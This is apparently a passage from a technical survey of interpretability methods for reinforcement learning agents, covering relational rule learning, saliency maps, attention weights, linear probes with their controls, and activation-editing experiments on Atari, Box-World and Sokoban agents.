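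DORA, an older model from psychology, learns its relations from examples. Puebla and Doumas (2022) report in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* that it could learn relations from pictures of simple scenes and then use them in *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. After learning *Breakout* by reward, it could play *Pong* with no further training.

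*Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) attributes the transfer to DORA matching relations that have the same form. DORA represents a move by comparing two positions of the paddle. In *Breakout*, a move can give moreX(paddle2, paddle1), meaning that paddle2 is further along the horizontal axis than paddle1. In *Pong*, where the paddle moves vertically, a move can give moreY(paddle2, paddle1). DORA matches these two relations and uses the match to infer the rest of the *Pong* rule from the *Breakout* rule. For example, "if the ball is further along the horizontal axis than the paddle, move that way" becomes the same rule for the vertical axis.

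Giving a network positions relative to the player does not provide this kind of transfer. A network trained this way on *Breakout* would learn to react to the ball's horizontal distance from the paddle. In *Pong* it would need to react to the vertical distance, which is a separate input. DORA can transfer between the two games because it represents "further along" separately from the objects and can match relations that play the same role. But both games reward following a ball with a paddle, so this one success doesn't show how well the method would transfer between less similar games.

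People also made DORA's task easier by selecting in advance the small set of relations it learned its policies from. Puebla and Doumas explain this choice by noting that standard reinforcement learning works poorly with large numbers of relations.

Their own model learns which relations to use within each game. In *Breakout*, they gave it four comparisons: the horizontal and vertical positions of the paddle relative to the ball, and of the ball relative to where it was a moment earlier. For each action, the model starts with a single estimate of future reward. Once it has enough experience, it tests whether dividing situations by one of the comparisons separates good outcomes from bad ones. If a statistical test supports the division, the model adds that comparison to a decision tree.

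The form of the questions affected the scores. When each question allowed three answers (more, the same or less), eight of ten training runs averaged above 50 points per game. When each question was true-or-false, such as whether the paddle was to the right of the ball, three of ten runs did. Both versions gave the model access to the same facts, but it took two true-or-false questions to distinguish left, level and right.

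The rules in these trees apply to particular objects in one game, unlike DORA's rules, and Puebla and Doumas leave generalising them to a later process. But a person can read the trees, as with SCoBots, and see which relation each choice depends on.

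## Saliency maps and attention weights

Unlike a decision tree, a network that plays from pixels doesn't show which comparison led to a move. Researchers therefore often look at a saliency map, or importance map, which colours each part of the screen by how strongly it affects the network's output.

### How to make a saliency map

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced a simple way to measure how much one spot on the screen matters. They blur the screen around it, feed the blurred screen to the network and measure how much the output changes. Blurring mostly just makes it harder to locate things such as the ball, whereas covering the spot with a grey square would add edges and a new colour, which might also affect the network.

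Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask whose values are highest at the chosen spot and fall smoothly towards 0 further away. The altered frame is, pixel by pixel,

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the spot is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores:

S = ½ Σ (score on I − score on I′)²

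If three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the blur changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0, then S = ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarge the grid of results to the size of the screen and lay it over the frame as a colour. They make a second map for the critic's estimate of future reward. Other methods hide patches completely or use random masks, but *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods and describes the same basic procedure for all of them.

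Because the formula squares the changes in score and adds them up, S doesn't show which actions gained or lost. A spot can also be bright without affecting the policy. If a blur added 1 to all three scores in the example, S would be 1.5, but the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used scores rather than probabilities because the scores gave sharper maps.

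### Three bright patches in *Pong*

Maps of the *Pong* agents that relied on the opponent marked the ball and both paddles, which, as Blüml and colleagues warn, misleads viewers.

Two different rules could produce those three patches. One agent might move to the ball's height and aim its return away from the opponent. Another might move to the opponent's height and use the ball only to judge when the return is due. Blurring any of the three objects would disturb both agents. The map has one number for each place on the screen, but a relation involves two places, so the map can't show whether the network compares them. In the berry world, a map would reveal the lamp policy, since the lamp would be bright and the berry dark. But the comparing policy and the memorising policy both depend on the two positions, so their maps could look the same.

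A dark patch is also hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues trained a *Pong* agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the map showed little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, and so was not robust. Another possible explanation is that the network may still have held the ball's rough position in memory, because it retains information from earlier frames and the method blurs only the current one. Hiding the ball for several frames in a row would help decide between these explanations.

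### Testing the claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using these maps. They collected 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence, drawn from 11 papers in a set of 90. Forty of the claims explained what an agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three cases, researchers suspected from the maps that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent was memorising positions. They added a pellet beside a path the agent knew from training, and the agent carried on without eating it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

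Atrey and colleagues make a claim testable by stating it in three parts: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to certain behaviour. They then change the game in a way that should leave the supposed representation intact, and check whether the saliency map responds as the claim predicts. They make the changes in Toybox, the rewritten Atari games mentioned earlier, so the game itself draws the screen the agent sees, whereas blurring creates a screen that could never occur in play.

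They tested three claims this way. The first concerned *Breakout*, where a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind them. A bright patch on the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, the patch faded as the tunnel moved left and brightened as the tunnel moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together, which preserved their arrangement apart from the reversal, also changed the pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

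The second claim came from *Amidar*, where the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position along its route. Atrey and colleagues repeatedly reset the displayed number, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected how many points the agent earned to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in points earned and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27.

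This result supports the saliency map more than it first appears to. The map marked a number that should be irrelevant to where the player goes next, and changing that number did disturb the agent's play. The map did not show how the agent used the number, or how much a particular change would harm its play.

The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. In ordinary play, maps made by blurring show a weak pattern of this kind, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction, so the original pattern may have come from something else that tends to accompany closeness in ordinary play. Maps made by masking objects showed no consistent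 pattern even in ordinary play.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the maps than against the agents. The maps did not support the claims about tunnels and nearby enemies, but those claims could still be true, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the map changed and not where the agent aimed or whether it dodged. An agent might avoid nearby enemies even if their brightness on the map doesn't depend on their distance. Atrey and colleagues also tested only two games and one training algorithm, A2C.

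### Attention weights in Box-World

Attention weights seem better suited than saliency maps to finding relations, because each weight is computed for a pair of entities. In Box-World, Zambaldi and colleagues examined the weights for objects on the path to the gem. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent, which might help the network work out where the key and agent are relative to each other.

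In the version with arbitrary codes instead of colours, keys still attended to their locks, and locks also attended to their keys. All the objects attended to the agent's location, and the agent and the gem attended to each other and to themselves. Keys and locks had no matching colours to link them, so the network must have learned the pairings during training.

The attention weights are good evidence that the network computes which key goes with which lock. But Zambaldi and colleagues describe them as reflecting the agent's options, and the weights do not show how the network chooses between two locks that fit the same key.

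A more general objection is that a weight shows where information may flow, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it. Attention multiplies each weight by a separate value. Suppose a key object gives a weight of 0.9 to a lock and 0.1 to the agent, and that for some feature the lock's value is 0.1 and the agent's is 5. The lock then contributes 0.09 to the result and the agent 0.5, although the lock has nine times the weight. If the two values were equal, shifting weight from one to the other would not change the result.

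Even a large contribution can be interpreted in several ways. Each cell combines neighbouring pixels, so the cell at a lock may also encode the colour of the key inside the box. The weight would be the same whether the network was retrieving the lock's position, the contents of the box or both. Later layers might discard the result. To find out whether the agent relies on the link, a researcher would have to change the weights and see whether the agent goes to a different lock. Zambaldi and colleagues did not report such a test. Their evidence that the agent uses what it has learned is its success on longer chains and unfamiliar pairs.

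### Following saliency through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use "attention" in another sense, to mean the saliency that falls on each object. They reduce many saliency maps to a short profile of the amount on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and track that profile through training.

Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total the same. To build a profile, the researchers first find the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90 per cent of the output. They then trace each of these neurons back to the screen and add up the relevance of the pixels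 that belong to each object:

profile of an object = average over screens of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(object)

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₖ(object) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that neuron. For example, if two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball's pixels have relevances of 0.5 to the first and 0.25 to the second, the ball's entry for that screen is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The researchers used the same 50 labelled screens throughout training, so any change in a profile comes from a change in the network.

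They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Breakout*, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

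To see whether this difference mattered, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and ran the agents again. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. As a control, the researchers changed the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms. The profiles therefore matched the agents' robustness to both changes, though the researchers tested only *Breakout*.

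The match could be a coincidence, since there are only four algorithms and they fall into two pairs. DQN and QR-DQN also differ from the other two in that they store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The researchers therefore varied the buffer size, with three agents per setting. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. This makes a real connection more likely, although the effect was weaker in QR-DQN and changing the buffer size affects more than the profile.

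A second experiment compared the profiles with agents' choices. In a custom version of *Pong* with two balls, Beylier and colleagues varied which ball earned rewards, then gave agents 100 trials in which the agents could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Even when the second ball earned nothing, it kept some saliency and the agents sometimes played it, a habit that their training scores would not have revealed.

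An object's share of the saliency is less reliable than the difference in that share between agents. In the custom game, doubling the ball's size increased its share before any training. Three other saliency methods assigned more than 60 per cent of saliency to the background, but all three reproduced DQN and QR-DQN's strong preference for bricks.

A profile also has no entries for relations between objects, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that labelling objects may obscure features such as distances and velocities, and that a profile alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature. In *Breakout*, the profile highlighted the bricks, but only the recolouring showed that the agents depended on how the bricks looked.

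### Finding something to test

Saliency maps are most useful when the misleading cue is somewhere that nothing important should be. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move. They trained some networks with these hints and others with random ones, all to copy the expert rather than to earn rewards. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones depended on the hints.

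They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout*. The share who judged the agent with random hints to have the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 per cent without saliency maps to 58.1 per cent after seeing them. An agent's reliance on the opponent in *Pong* is harder to detect this way, because viewers expect a sensible player to watch the opponent and see nothing odd when the map highlights it.

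A patch missing from a saliency map can also be a useful clue. Several partly trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents appeared to track the corridors they had cleared, but not the ghosts or even Pac-Man, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. A researcher could add a penalty and retrain the agents. If the ghosts then became bright on the map, the researcher could move a ghost into an agent's path and see whether the agent turns away.

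## Reading facts out of an agent's activations

An agent's activations may encode information about a ghost even when a saliency map doesn't highlight it. A researcher can test for this by training a probe to predict a fact such as "a ghost is close to Pac-Man" from the activations, though the probe's score means little without comparisons.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher first chooses a fact and finds a way to label it automatically. Atari games keep the positions of objects in memory, so a program can label thousands of screens. The agent then plays with its weights fixed, and at each step the researcher records the activations of one layer together with the label. A linear probe turns these activations into a probability that the fact holds:

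p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe computes w·h by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the activations are 0.8 and −0.5, the weights are 2 and 1, and b is −0.3, then w·h + b is 0.8 and p is about 0.69. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 when the fact holds and close to 0 when it does not.

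The researcher then tests the probe on new states, which should come from separate games. Successive frames in a game are nearly identical, so splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the test states into the fitting data.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If a fact holds in 10 per cent of states, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes reinforcement learning policies for the hidden state of their environment, therefore reports

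recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on this fact has a recovery of (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.5. For a quantity such as the ball's height, a linear probe outputs w·h + b directly, and researchers usually report R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

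Probe results also depend on which states are used. An agent's own play may keep it in a small part of the environment, where a few features are enough to guess the fact. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore also fits probes to states from random play.

### Three controls

The first control is a probe on the raw observation. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the score is no evidence that the network computed anything. The second is a probe on the same network before training. Even random weights combine the inputs in many ways, and some of the combinations may happen to make the fact easy to read.

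The third control tests whether the probe could have learned the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language networks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers had probed ELMo, which represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

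| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained only a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its score of 97.3 per cent may reflect the probe's own learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the information is in the network.

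*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task only memorises, so the control may be too unlike the real task to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how short a code for the labels can be made using the activations. A video game also has no obvious equivalent of a word, since exactly the same screen may rarely recur. The researcher has to decide what a probe might memorise, such as the agent's location, and give each location its own random label.

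Some studies instead shuffle the labels across all frames. This leaves nothing consistent to memorise, so the control mainly tests whether information has leaked from the fitting data into the test data.

### The lamp in the probe

None of these controls is enough to detect the lamp policy from the berry world. Suppose its network discards both positions and keeps a single activation that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. Because the lamp always matches the berry's side in ordinary states, a probe for "the berry is to the right" is correct in all 20 arrangements, even though the network has discarded the berry's position.

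The researcher can fix this by including states in which the lamp and the relation disagree. Recording each arrangement twice, once with the lamp lit and once with it dark, gives 40 states. The lamp now carries no information about the berry's side, so any probe on the lamp policy's activation gets exactly 20 of them right. A probe on a network that keeps both positions in a simple form can get all 40 right.

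The new states need to be in both the fitting data and the test data. If a network encodes both the lamp and the relation, a probe fitted only to ordinary states can fit them equally well using either one. It may use the lamp and then fail whenever the lamp is reversed, even though the network also encodes the relation.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers insert them elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so they had detected more than position.

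In the berry world, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels among states with the same lamp setting. This changes nothing in ordinary states, because every state with a lit lamp has the label "right". The real probe and the control would therefore score the same, correctly showing that these states can't distinguish the lamp from the relation.

### Two hundred facts about capture the flag

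*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports an early and unusually broad probing study of agents that played capture the flag in a version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and a tagged player drops the flag. The agents received only pixels and game points, played on randomly generated maps, and won more often than strong human players.

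The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied each at five points in time, from 20 frames before the current moment to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 facts. The questions included whether the agent was carrying the flag, had recently seen its teammate or would soon reach the opponent's base. For each fact, they fitted a linear probe to the agent's memory state, using 4.5 million game situations and holding out whole games for testing.

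The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random state where the fact holds above a random state where it doesn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For "both flags are stray", meaning that both have been dropped away from their bases, the probe reached 91 per cent on the main agent and 70 per cent on a simpler agent trained by playing against itself.

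Jaderberg and colleagues counted an agent as having knowledge of a fact if a probe could decode it with "sufficient accuracy", but they gave no threshold, so there is no count of how many of the 200 facts the agent knew at each stage. Instead, they tracked the average rescaled AUC score over 450,000 training games. The average rose, but this could mean either that a few facts became much easier to decode or that many became slightly easier. The order in which facts became decodable is more informative. Facts about the agent's own base came first, followed by facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later.

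The agent came to encode a few facts in single neurons. After about 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron tracked it closely. The researchers counted a neuron as encoding a fact only if a simple cut-off on its activation classified more than 97 per cent of 450,000 steps correctly. That test is demanding for a fact that holds half the time, but if a fact holds in only 2 per cent of steps, always answering "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time and would pass.

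The study compared the trained agent with an untrained one, but reported no probes on raw pixels or random labels. A probe on raw pixels would have been useful because the game shows each player's flag status on the screen, so a probe for "Do I have the flag?" might succeed by detecting what is displayed. Questions about the past are better evidence because the answer may no longer be visible, in which case the agent must have kept it in memory. Questions about the near future are harder to interpret. An agent already heading for the opponent's base will soon be there, so the probe may be detecting the agent's next moves instead of a prediction about the game.

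### Simulators of *Breakout* and *Pong*

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to two learned simulators of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. Such a simulator learns to predict the next screens of a game, and an agent can then practise inside it. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols that come next. DIAMOND starts from noise and removes it step by step until a predicted screen remains. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game and took the true positions from the game's memory. These are the linear probes' R² values for *Breakout*, using the best layer of each simulator:

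| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The perfect scores for the paddle and the game score are not evidence of learning, since a probe can read both straight from the pixels. The ball result is better evidence, because the raw-pixel probe fails there, scoring −1.31. But always guessing the average position would score 0, so that probe fit accidental patterns in its thousands of inputs. A more tightly constrained probe might have done better, so the gap between pixels and simulator may be smaller than it looks. The untrained network is also a weak control, because it scored −1.14 even on the paddle.

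In IRIS, a probe on the component that compresses a single screen recovers the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, before the transformer makes any prediction. The transformer raises the R² by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals with change over time, which a probe on one frame can't fully assess.

The type of probe can greatly change the result. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball scored −0.27 and a probe with hidden layers scored 0.91. That layer contains the ball's position, but not in a form that a weighted sum of activations can recover.

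In *Pong*, R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both simulators, probably because there are no bricks and fewer objects.

Zhang also edited IRIS's activations on *Breakout* by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to them. Larger edits changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that the simulator uses the information, but the result shows only that the predictions are sensitive to these activations, not that the simulator uses them as the ball's position. A larger edit in almost any direction might change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, though *When Does Reward Teach State?* includes one for its own edits. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved as the edit implied.

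Even with better controls, we would learn little about agents from these results. A simulator has to represent the ball to draw it on the next screen, but a policy trained by reward needs to represent only what helps it choose an action. For example, an agent could practise inside a simulator that tracks the ball perfectly and still learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### High scores without the expected structure

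Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the standard test is too easy to pass. A wide enough layer with random weights computes so many mixtures of its inputs that some weighted sum of those mixtures will match almost any smoothly varying quantity. In their simulation, each input depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 units.

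One proposal is to reverse the probe and measure how much of the activations' variance the facts can predict. Suppose the activations in a layer have a total variance of 10, and a linear function of the ball's position predicts 2 of that. The reverse score is 0.2, even if an ordinary probe can read the position perfectly. In a simulation where the facts were two numbers, an untrained network with 1,024 units had a reverse score of about 0.2. A network trained to report the numbers scored 0.78, and one trained with an added penalty on large weights scored 0.99. Ordinary probes had an R² of 1 on both trained networks, so they could not distinguish them.

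Networks trained on real images fell in between. One of them, DINOv3, gave an R² of 0.88 for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The same network before training gave 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The reverse scores were 0.18 after training and 0.02 before. Training clearly added something that random mixing does not provide, but the positions accounted for only a small part of what the network represented.

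These were image networks, not agents, and a low reverse score would not count against an agent in the same way. A *Pong* agent might use only 1 per cent of its activity to represent whether the ball is above the paddle, yet base every move on that fact. The argument still shows why the untrained control is necessary. Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest checking whether a probe still works when the scene's appearance changes, which is closer to what we want to know about an agent. When they fitted probes on one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

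A second result distinguishes what a network encodes from how well it works in use. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a learned simulator on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. The simulator turns each image into 192 numbers. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the simulator and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal image, measured by the distance between their lists of numbers.

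The four versions differed in what else they had to predict during training, such as the action that led from one image to the next:

| Version | Probe for state (R²) | Probe for last action (R²) | Probe for action towards goal (R²) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra predictions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Action between two images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| Four extra predictions | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
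| Action between images, and action towards goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

No probe score differed by more than 0.03 between versions, while success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the planner depends on distances, which a linear probe ignores. Suppose one of the 192 numbers tracks the block but varies only between 0 and 0.01, while another tracks something irrelevant and varies between 0 and 100. A probe can multiply the first by a large weight and read the block's position exactly. The planner adds up squared differences without weights, so the irrelevant number determines almost all of the distance.

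To test this, they measured how well the simulator's distances ranked random plans by their true distance from the goal. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the first version and 0.41 to 0.42 for the other three. This helps explain why the first version did worst, but not why success among the others ranged from 64 to 93 per cent. Each version had only one training run. With ten times as much training, the best version's lead over the first shrank to 2.7 points, so the differences in success may mostly reflect how quickly each version learned.

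Probes did detect the failure of a fifth version, which was trained without the part that keeps the encodings spread out. Its R² for the state was −6.14, and it succeeded 2 per cent of the time. But among the planner's other versions, some with equal probe scores clearly differed in their ability to act. This result applies less directly to a policy, because a policy's later layers can learn to amplify a faint signal.

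### Choosing the facts

A probe detects only the fact it was trained to detect. If a researcher finds the ball's position in a *Pong* agent's activations, the agent may still be following the opponent. The list of facts to probe for should therefore include cues the agent might be using by mistake, though these can be hard to guess in advance. Probing for 200 facts instead of two makes missing such a cue less likely, but people still choose the 200 based on what they think matters in the game.

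The agent may also represent a different relation from the one the researcher probes for. Suppose a *Freeway* agent represents "a car will hit me within half a second" and the researcher probes for "a car is just to the left of the chicken". The two often agree, so the probe might be right in 80 per cent of states. The researcher could then mistake complete knowledge of the first relation for partial knowledge of the second. Fitting probes for several versions of the relation, with different distances and speeds, would help to tell these cases apart.

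### Relations as distinct from positions

Zhang's probes predicted positions and scores, not relations, but some relations can be read by combining position probes. If one set of weights reads the ball's horizontal position and another reads the paddle's, subtracting the second set from the first gives weights that read how far the ball is to the right of the paddle. IRIS carries both positions in every layer of its transformer, so whether the ball is right of the paddle must be roughly readable there too. But the probe does the subtraction, so the simulator may never have compared the two positions.

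A better test is a relation that no weighted sum of the inputs can give, such as "the berry is next to the agent" in the berry world. The raw input has one on-off unit for each square of each object, so a linear probe on it adds one number for the agent's square, one for the berry's square, and a constant. The result has to be positive for agent 1 with berry 2 and for agent 4 with berry 5, but not for agent 1 with berry 5 or agent 4 with berry 2. The first two results would then have a positive sum and the last two would not. This is impossible because both sums add up the same numbers. If a linear probe reads "next to" perfectly from a later layer, the network must have combined the two positions. An untrained network might have done so by chance, so the untrained control is still necessary.

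The same problem arises with facts about change over time. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) includes a probe that receives three successive sets of activations at once. Such a probe could calculate an object's speed from its change in position, even if no single set of activations contains the speed.

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) tests for relations directly. It studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions and learned from demonstrations instead of reward. The researchers fitted probes at each of 33 layers to predict whether relations such as left-of, behind, inside and on held between particular pairs of objects. Other probes predicted facts about the task, such as whether the arm should now move towards the plate.

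Probes for relations of this kind need a control for the stage of the task. When a robot puts a bowl on a plate, "the bowl is on the plate" is false until the end and then true, so a probe could score well by detecting that the task is nearly over. Shuffling the labels among moments at the same stage, as in the language-model study, would show whether it does. Adding scenes in which the bowl starts on the plate would too.

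*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probes the same model for how the state will change over the next several steps. A policy trained to act is more relevant here than a simulator, but its activations also contain its next action. The probe may therefore read the coming change from the planned movement, even if the model has predicted nothing. Bush and colleagues had a related problem with their probes for plans in Sokoban, which is one reason they then edited the plans.

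Another approach compares the probe weights for different relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the weights for "above" and "below" point in opposite directions, as they should if the model treats the two as opposites. This test is informative only if the probe must also distinguish other relations, such as "in front of", because the weights of a probe that chooses only between "above" and "below" would be opposite automatically.

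Box-World with arbitrary codes, where nothing in the picture shows which key fits which lock, would be a good environment in which to probe for a relation. A researcher could train a probe for "this lock fits the key the agent is holding" on some of the pairings the agent has learned and test it on the others. Raw pixels and an untrained network contain no information about the other pairings, so a high score would suggest that the trained network represents all fitting locks in a common way. The probe might still be detecting only the lock the agent is about to walk to. Forks can test for this, because two locks there fit the same key and the agent heads for only one of them. A probe that detects fit should classify both locks as fitting.

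## Changing an agent's internal state and watching what it does

Causal interventions test whether an agent acts on the information in its activations, which a probe can't show. They edit the activations while keeping the screen the same.

In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied the maze agent that often ran to the top right corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Editing the activations that track the cheese changed the agent's route, so the route depended at least partly on those activations.

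### Making an edit and checking it

Researchers can use a linear probe's weights as a direction for editing an agent's activations. The example probe in the last section put the probability of a fact at about 0.69 when the activations were 0.8 and −0.5. Subtracting the probe's weights, 2 and 1, changes the activations to −1.2 and −1.5 and lowers that probability to about 0.015. This drop follows from arithmetic alone, so the experiment is to run the rest of the network on the edited activations and observe how the agent acts.

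The researcher should predict the new action in advance, then compare how often it occurs with the edit, without it, and with a random vector of the same length added instead. The unedited runs show how often the agent would have taken the action anyway, and the random-vector runs show how often any disturbance of that size produces it. The random-vector comparison matters most when the agent has few options, since an agent diverted from one of two routes will often take the other.

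Another comparison uses an edit that encodes a different target location. Suppose a maze has three exits, and the agent goes left whether the edit places the cheese at the left exit or the top exit. The edit then affects the agent, but not by changing where it locates the cheese.

### Routes inside a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues ran the most complete study of this kind on an agent trained by reward. Their agent plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Their version has an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a grid that marks each square as one of seven types, such as a wall or a box on a target, so it does not have to recognise objects in pixels.

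The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them mainly by combining them with the numbers for neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

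Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two facts about each square: which side the agent will next enter it from, and which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They obtained the correct labels by letting the agent finish the level.

They then trained linear probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers stored for a single square, or from a patch of three by three squares. The comparison probes received the raw board instead. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", the researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most instances of a value and is usually right when it reports that value. These are the scores averaged over the five values, with the range across the three layers:

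| Fact | One square, activations | One square, raw board | 3×3 patch, activations | 3×3 patch, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side from which the agent enters | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The activation probes had an easy advantage in the single-square comparison, because one square of the raw board doesn't show where the other objects are. The larger patch is a fairer comparison, and the activation probes still did much better. Widening the patch also helped the raw-board probes far more than the activation probes, so the network appears to store what it has computed about a square at that square.

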